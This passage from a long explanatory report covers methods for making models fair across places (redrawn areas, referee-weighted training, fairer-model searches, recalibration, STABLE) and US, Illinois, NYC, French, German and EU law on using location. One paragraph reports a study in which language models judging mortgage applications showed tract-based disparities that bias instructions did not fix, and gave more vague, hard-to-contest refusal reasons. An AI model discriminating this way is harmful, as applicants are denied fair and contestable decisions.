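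A fair comparison therefore needs maps with similar numbers of areas. The researchers used school data from Los Angeles (1,153 records) and Houston (966) to predict whether a school's average score on the ACT, a college admission test, reached 22. Their maps had much lower calibration error than standard ones and similar accuracy. A version that retrained the model after every round of cuts did even better, but took 189 seconds instead of 102.

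The advantage was greatest on the most detailed maps, but ten rounds of cuts can produce 1,024 areas, almost one for every record in Los Angeles, and calibration is not very informative in an area with one school. A regulator should also be wary of letting a lender choose its own areas, and should check the new model's errors in the old districts.

### Training harder on weak regions

Xie and colleagues change how the model is trained and leave the map unchanged. They first train a neural network in the ordinary way. Before each further pass through the data, a "referee" program divides the map into a grid and measures the model's performance in each cell. It then sets a separate learning rate for each cell, which controls how strongly the model adjusts to examples from that cell.

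Suppose the expected performance is 0.60 and four cells score 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40. The last three fall short by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The referee rescales these shortfalls so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The first two cells then get a learning rate of 0, the third gets a third of the normal rate, and the fourth gets the full rate, so the model learns only from the two weakest cells in that pass. The grid keeps changing during training so that the model doesn't become fair for only one set of boundaries.

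They tested this on their Californian crop model, using 24 different grids. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed crops and false identifications. On an average grid, the typical gap between a cell's score and the expected one fell from 0.057 to 0.046, while the overall score barely changed (0.572 before, 0.573 after). A simpler method, which added a penalty for unfairness to the training objective, reduced the gap only to 0.055.

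Crops are an easier case than loans because the researchers had a label for every location, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Extra weight also can't make up for missing data. If borrowers in a mining town default when the mine closes and the model has no data on employers, giving that town more weight may only make the model fit chance patterns there.

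### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that one of them may also select far fewer members of a particular group. A lender can therefore build many models and choose one that performs about as well as the best but has smaller gaps in selection rates between groups.

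*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that lenders' searches for fairer models vary widely, partly because regulators have given little precise guidance. Some firms build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1 to 2% of the best.

Critics worry that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives firms a way to show that they have searched enough. Further searching loses value because each new model is less likely to improve on the best so far. If each candidate model's gap is an independent random draw, for example, the chance that the next one beats the best of n so far is 1/(n + 1), or 1% after 99 models. The best model's measured gap will also be small partly by luck, so the lender should measure it again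 on applicants whose data were not used in the search.

Trying different types of model is an easier way to start. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five types on US mortgage applications from 2021. The gap in equal opportunity between Black and white applicants was 5 percentage points for a method that copies the decisions on the most similar past applicants, 6 for logistic regression and 24 for a random forest. The random forest was also the most accurate, so choosing a fairer type would have meant giving up some accuracy.

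The study had no repayment data, so it assumed that every approved borrower repaid and that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. A model therefore counted as accurate if it matched the lenders' decisions. A lender with real repayment records might find a different tradeoff.

### Adjusting a model to a new place

The easiest way to adapt a model to a new place is to recalibrate it. In the first section's third town, 60% of people with a score of 0.8 would repay, as would 10% of those with a score of 0.2. A lender that has collected enough local outcomes can replace the two scores with 0.6 and 0.1. Unlike a correction that uses only the base rate, recalibration can work even when the difference between the places isn't pure label shift, but it needs more data. The standard error of the 60% estimate is about 7 percentage points with 50 borrowers at that score, and about 2.4 with 400.

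Recalibration makes the predicted probabilities match local outcomes, but it can reduce access to credit. If the lender requires a 75% chance of repayment, it approves half the town before recalibration and nobody afterward. It avoids 20 defaults but turns away 30 people who would have repaid. Recalibration also reproduces any flaws in the local outcome data. A court that recalibrates to arrests will raise everyone's risk score in a heavily policed county, even if people there offend no more than elsewhere.

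Recalibration normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so an institution whose imported model ranks people badly has to refit it on local data. Institutions in small places can combine local and national figures. Suppose 20% of borrowers default nationally, and county rates typically differ from that by 5 percentage points. If 30% of a county's 64 recorded borrowers defaulted, the chance error in the local rate is also about 5 points, so the lender should weight the two rates equally and estimate 25%. If the same local rate came from 400 borrowers, the lender should give it about 86% of the weight and estimate 28.6%.

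*Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness* (2024) applies the referee idea to this problem. The referee learns from many regions how to set learning rates, then sets them as the model adapts to a new region from a few examples. In tests on crop monitoring and transport safety, this made performance more even between locations while overall quality stayed similar.

### Training for a different mix of people

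*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* introduces STABLE, a method that requires no data from the new place. As in the earlier example of the segregated city, a model's overall rate of favourable predictions changes with the mix of groups. Ordinary fairness methods limit only the gap between the groups' rates. STABLE also sets a target for the overall rate and limits the average squared distance from that target across a wide range of possible mixes.

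To do this, it trains 30 logistic regressions on the same records, each weighted to imitate a different mix of groups. It adds some deliberately simple or distorted models, then calculates the combination with the lowest estimated error that stays within the limit. The finished model doesn't require race as an input.

The researchers trained it on Californians to predict high incomes and tested it in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. The table gives the results for statistical parity. The last column shows the largest difference in any state between the overall rate and the target.

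| Method | Accuracy | Average racial gap | Furthest from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Limit on the gap during training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty, an earlier method for unknown shifts | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

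STABLE more than halved the racial gap and stayed closest to the target, with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers aimed for equal opportunity instead, STABLE cut the gap from 8.1 points to 2.2. It took about four minutes to train, roughly twice as long as the method that limits the gap during training. But on an older income dataset, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the limit on the gap was tight.

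The researchers set a limit of 1 point on the racial gap for every adjusted method, but STABLE's average gap was 5 points. Its guarantee assumes that only each group's share of the population changes, while the characteristics of people within each group stay the same. White workers in a rural state may have different jobs and ages from white Californians, so the assumption fails to some extent.

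A constant overall rate is also a questionable goal. The target came from the unadjusted model's predictions in California. In a state where fewer people earn high incomes, an accurate model should predict high incomes for fewer people. A lender that held its approval rate steady in a town with a lower repayment rate would make more bad loans there.

### Collecting data from neglected areas

None of these methods can learn much about people missing from the records, which is a reason to collect new data from neglected areas, as Saxena and colleagues recommend. They also warn that data from mobile apps can underrepresent some groups, because phone types and app use vary with age and income.

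They give no figures for the cost, but suppose a lender makes 400 experimental loans in a district it has avoided, earning $500 on each repaid loan and losing $3,000 on each default. If 30% of borrowers default, it loses $220,000. If only 10% default, it makes $60,000 and has found a new market. A trial of 100 loans would risk a quarter as much but double the margin of error in the estimated default rate.

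Defaulting also harms borrowers by damaging their credit records. Experiments by the police are harder to justify. Sending patrols to districts at random would improve the crime data, but innocent residents would be stopped more often and get nothing in return.

### Do protected groups benefit?

Saxena and colleagues complain that researchers rarely check this, and their complaint applies to smooth curves, redrawn areas and the referee. The tests of these methods didn't measure effects on racial groups. Making approval rates equal across areas can widen the gap between groups. The lender in the second section approved 50% of applicants in area A and 70% in area B, which left a gap of 12 points between group X and everyone else. If it instead approved 60% in each area, but gave all the extra approvals in A to people outside group X and made all the cuts in B within group X, that gap would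 grow.

| | Area A | Area B | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X approved | 400 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 44% |
| Others approved | 200 of 200 | 560 of 800 | 76% |
| All applicants approved | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The gap between the areas has disappeared, and the gap between the groups has grown to 32 points.

The evidence is better for methods that target race directly, though the results are mixed. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, used data on 232,057 homes in San Antonio. Building a fairness limit into training improved a measure of whether predictions were independent of race and ethnicity by about 23%, and a measure that takes actual prices into account by about 6%. Removing the correlation between the inputs and race beforehand made no significant difference. In earlier work, Samad and colleagues trained mortgage models to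 produce similar distributions of scores for different groups. They report that this cut racial disparities in approvals by 13%, and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without making the models less accurate.

Telling a language model to be fair doesn't seem to work reliably. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications with identical finances, one from a mostly minority tract and one from a mostly white tract. Instructions to avoid bias didn't consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. The instructions also widened the gap between the two kinds of tract in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a refusal, which is hard for an applicant to contest. Larger or newer models may respond differently.

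A lender could test any of these remedies by running the old and new models on the same recent applicants and comparing approvals by race, both within districts and overall. A lender that doesn't record race will have to estimate it, partly from addresses. Jafta and colleagues warn that an audit can give false confidence if it ignores the uncertainty in these estimates.

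## What does the law say about using location?

US federal law does not treat a person's address as a protected characteristic. A lender that marks down applications from a district breaks federal anti-discrimination law only if the rule discriminates by race or another protected characteristic. A borrower can try to prove disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. The borrower can also argue disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification.

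The lender in the second section's example approved 50% of applicants in area A and 70% in area B. Suppose the difference comes from a rule that takes 30 points off the score of every applicant from A, where most of group X lives. The lender approves 54% of group X and 66% of everyone else.

In a disparate-treatment case, the court would ask why the lender adopted the rule. If a manager chose A because of who lives there, the rule is redlining, even though it doesn't mention group X. If an algorithm picked A because more borrowers there had defaulted, and nobody at the lender had group X in mind, the claim would probably fail.

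Motive doesn't matter in a disparate-impact case. Under the test the US housing department (HUD) adopted in 2013, as HUD later summarised it, a policy with a discriminatory effect is unlawful if it isn't necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest, or if a less discriminatory alternative could also serve that interest. The 12-point gap is the discriminatory effect, and the lender would argue that it needs the rule to limit defaults. If the borrower then showed that using each applicant's own debts instead of the 30-point deduction would keep defaults the same and cut the gap to 6 points, the lender would lose. If every alternative led to substantially more defaults, the lender would probably win.

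### Federal law in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies have since acted against the rules and guidelines that apply disparate impact under three statutes.

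| | Credit | Housing, including mortgages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Housing Act | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act |
| Basis for disparate-impact claims | Disputed; no Supreme Court ruling | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 | Supreme Court ruling, 1971; in the statute since 1991 |
| Federal action in 2026 | CFPB removed them from its rules | HUD proposed removing its test | Justice Department called the official guidelines unconstitutional |

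The biggest change is in credit. For almost fifty years, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) recognised an "effects test" (disparate impact). CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test, effective 21 July. The new rule still bans neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. The 30-point deduction is therefore lawful under these rules unless somebody can prove that intention.

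Because the ban covers advantages too, it could apply to attempts to help. A lender that offered easier terms in a formerly redlined district to reach Black borrowers might face a disparate-treatment claim. It would be safer if its reason for offering those terms was that it had found good customers there whom its old model missed.

The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words or images that would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. Advertising that encourages one group no longer counts as discouraging people whom the lender didn't intend to reach. A lender that advertises only in area B, or closes its branch in area A, would be hard to challenge under this provision.

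National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule on behalf of two non-profit organisations and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. Borrowers can still ask a court to hold that ECOA itself allows disparate-impact claims, as one federal appeals court has done. But the statute protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so borrowers refused a loan now may find it hard to win damages.

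Mortgage applicants are in a stronger position because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations, and it still called this a proposal in a later document. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that if the regulations were removed, courts would judge claims without the agency's test. Claims could still be brought because they rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. A resident of area A could therefore challenge the deduction if the loan was for a house. For a car loan, the resident would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

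Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, which covers employment, so no agency can remove it. But in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. A job applicant marked down for living in area A can still sue, but can expect little help from the federal government.

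The Education Department abandoned its own disparate-impact standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Disputes such as the one over Boston's exam schools are instead about whether officials used neighbourhoods to change a school's racial mix. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), the housing alliance that is suing the CFPB.

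### The case for and against disparate impact

The CFPB relies mainly on ECOA's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but doesn't mention the effects of a lender's actions. Consumer groups reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase when discussing disparate impact in its 1971 employment decision, three years before Congress passed ECOA. They add that the Fair Housing Act's section on lending has no wording about effects either, yet the court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB answers that a closely connected part of that Act does have such wording, while no part of ECOA does.

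Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The report is good evidence of what some legislators intended, but courts now give much more weight to a statute's text. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

A second argument against disparate-impact liability is that it encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. The CFPB worries that lenders will consider race when they design their policies to avoid being sued, and the Justice Department makes a similar point about employers. Opponents of the CFPB's view object that it gave no examples of lenders doing this. But the concern has some basis, because lenders that search for less discriminatory models do compare approval rates by race. The question is whether that comparison harms anyone because of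 their race. If the lender then applies one formula to everybody, two applicants with the same finances and address will get the same score whatever their race.

Supporters of the CFPB's rule also argue that lenders already have a strong incentive to approve people who will repay. This incentive works only if lenders can identify those people, and they can't tell from their own records whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

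Opponents' best argument is that an automated model may give a postcode a low weight without anyone intending it. Intentional discrimination is hard to prove even when a person makes the decision, and a law that covers only intentional discrimination would leave the postcode's residents with no claim, however large the effect and however easily the lender could have avoided it. Disparate-impact law doesn't fully solve this problem, because the Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to identify the policy that caused the gap. This is easy when the policy is a 30-point deduction, but much harder when a model infers location from hundreds of inputs.

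### Illinois and zip codes

Illinois has gone in the opposite direction from the federal government. House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to ban employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. It also bans them from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes" and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions.

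Illinois HB 3773 bans using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes", words that legislators wouldn't have needed if they had wanted to forbid every use. Some guides still read the ban as absolute, including Techne AI's *Illinois HB 3773 Compliance Guide*, which claims that an AI system breaks the law if it uses zip codes as an input to a covered decision, whatever its designer intended. The ban covers proxies for every protected class, although Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act (HB 3773)* (2026) describes it as covering only proxies for race.

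Suppose a retailer in Chicago uses zip codes in three ways. First, its AI model learns a weight for each zip code from past employees' records and gives lower scores to applicants from a mostly Black district. This is the clearest violation because the weight may stand in for race, and even if a court decided that it did not, the ban on discriminatory effects could still apply.

Second, the retailer uses zip codes to estimate how long each applicant would take to get to work. Here, the zip code isn't obviously a proxy for anything except travel time. But if an AI system that relies on travel times rejects many more Black applicants, the ban on discriminatory effects could still apply. The statute doesn't state whether an employer can defend such a system by showing that long commutes lead to more absences.

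Third, the retailer doesn't know its applicants' race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes to check whether its system discriminates. Under a literal reading of the law, this uses zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. It would be strange for a court to punish an employer for checking whether it was complying with the law, but an employer might reasonably want clearer guidance before taking the risk.

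There is no such guidance yet. The Illinois Department of Human Rights released draft regulations in 2026 and planned a hearing for 10 June, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026). The department withdrew the draft on 2 June without a new timetable and had published no final rules by late August, according to Bright Defense's *Illinois AI Hiring Law Takes Effect Without Final Employer Rules* (2026). The law still applies, but it does not cover loans. The lender in the example could, without breaking this law, mark down a Chicago district when deciding on mortgages, but not when recruiting staff.

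### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited every year and to publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so the audit doesn't compare neighbourhoods.

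If an employer selected applicants at the same rates as the lender in the example, the ratio for group X would be 54/66, or 0.82, just above the traditional warning threshold of 0.8 in the EEOC's guidelines. The ratio for area A would be 50/70, or 0.71, but the city doesn't require anyone to calculate it. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not apply to lending.

### France and Germany

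In France, a 2014 law made place of residence a prohibited ground of discrimination, alongside characteristics such as origin and sex. The ban covers employment, goods and services. A resident of area A wouldn't need to show that the lender's rule harms an ethnic group, because the rule itself treats people differently by address. The law comes close to the protection that Saxena and colleagues want for poor families, although it also covers rich families.

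French law still allows a supplier of goods or services to treat people differently if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means. The lender could argue that limiting defaults is a legitimate aim, but would have to explain why it needs the address when it could examine each applicant's finances. An insurer that charges more in a flood zone has a better defence, because the risk comes from the location. French law also allows measures that favour residents of disadvantaged areas to promote equality, whereas the new US credit rules could make some similar programmes risky.

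Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act forbids the use of a credit score calculated exclusively from address data. If a score uses address data along with other information, the person must be notified beforehand. The lender in the example could therefore keep its deduction if the score had other inputs and the lender told applicants beforehand that it used their addresses. The section sets no maximum weight for address data, so even a score that depended almost entirely on the address could comply.

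The section's future is uncertain. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice expressed serious doubts about whether the section was compatible with EU data protection law. A German bill introduced in 2024 would have banned address data from such scores altogether, but parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election.

EU law also bans discrimination by ethnic origin, and this ban can cover rules about places. In one Bulgarian town, an electricity company put meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, instead of the usual 1.7 metres or so, and said this was because of tampering. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper there could rely on the ban even though she was not Roma. A lender could face a similar claim from any resident of a mostly Roma district that it marked down, but not from residents of a remote village with no ethnic minority.

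### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide school admissions or help police judge whether someone will reoffend. They also include systems used for life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether a lender must already comply depends on whether that postponement became law before the original date.

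Article 10 deals with the transfer of models between places. When developers train and test a high-risk system, their data must account for the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A company that trained a credit model on Danish borrowers and wanted to sell it in Portugal would have to consider how Portuguese borrowers differ. The Act presumes that a system meets this requirement if the developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used.

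But the article doesn't define how large a setting is or how much accuracy a model may lose. A developer could use data from all of Portugal and still have few records from its poorest rural districts. To enforce the requirement strictly, a regulator could ask for results from each region, including calibration and error rates, and a comparison with a locally trained model.

The requirement helps residents of area A much less. Local data would reflect the setting very well, but the model could use it to mark those residents down more precisely. The developer also has to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but EU law has no general ban on discrimination by place of residence. The lender might therefore satisfy Article 10 and still break French law.

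US credit rules have a narrower equivalent. A lender whose scoring system uses age as a predictive factor must validate the system on its own data and repeat the check periodically. The CFPB suggests comparing default rates at different scores, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those used to validate the system. A lender that buys a system built from other companies' records must test it on its own customers once it has the data. This test could show that a score transfers badly, but the rule does not require separate results for each place, so a national lender could test all its customers together and miss a score that works badly in one state.
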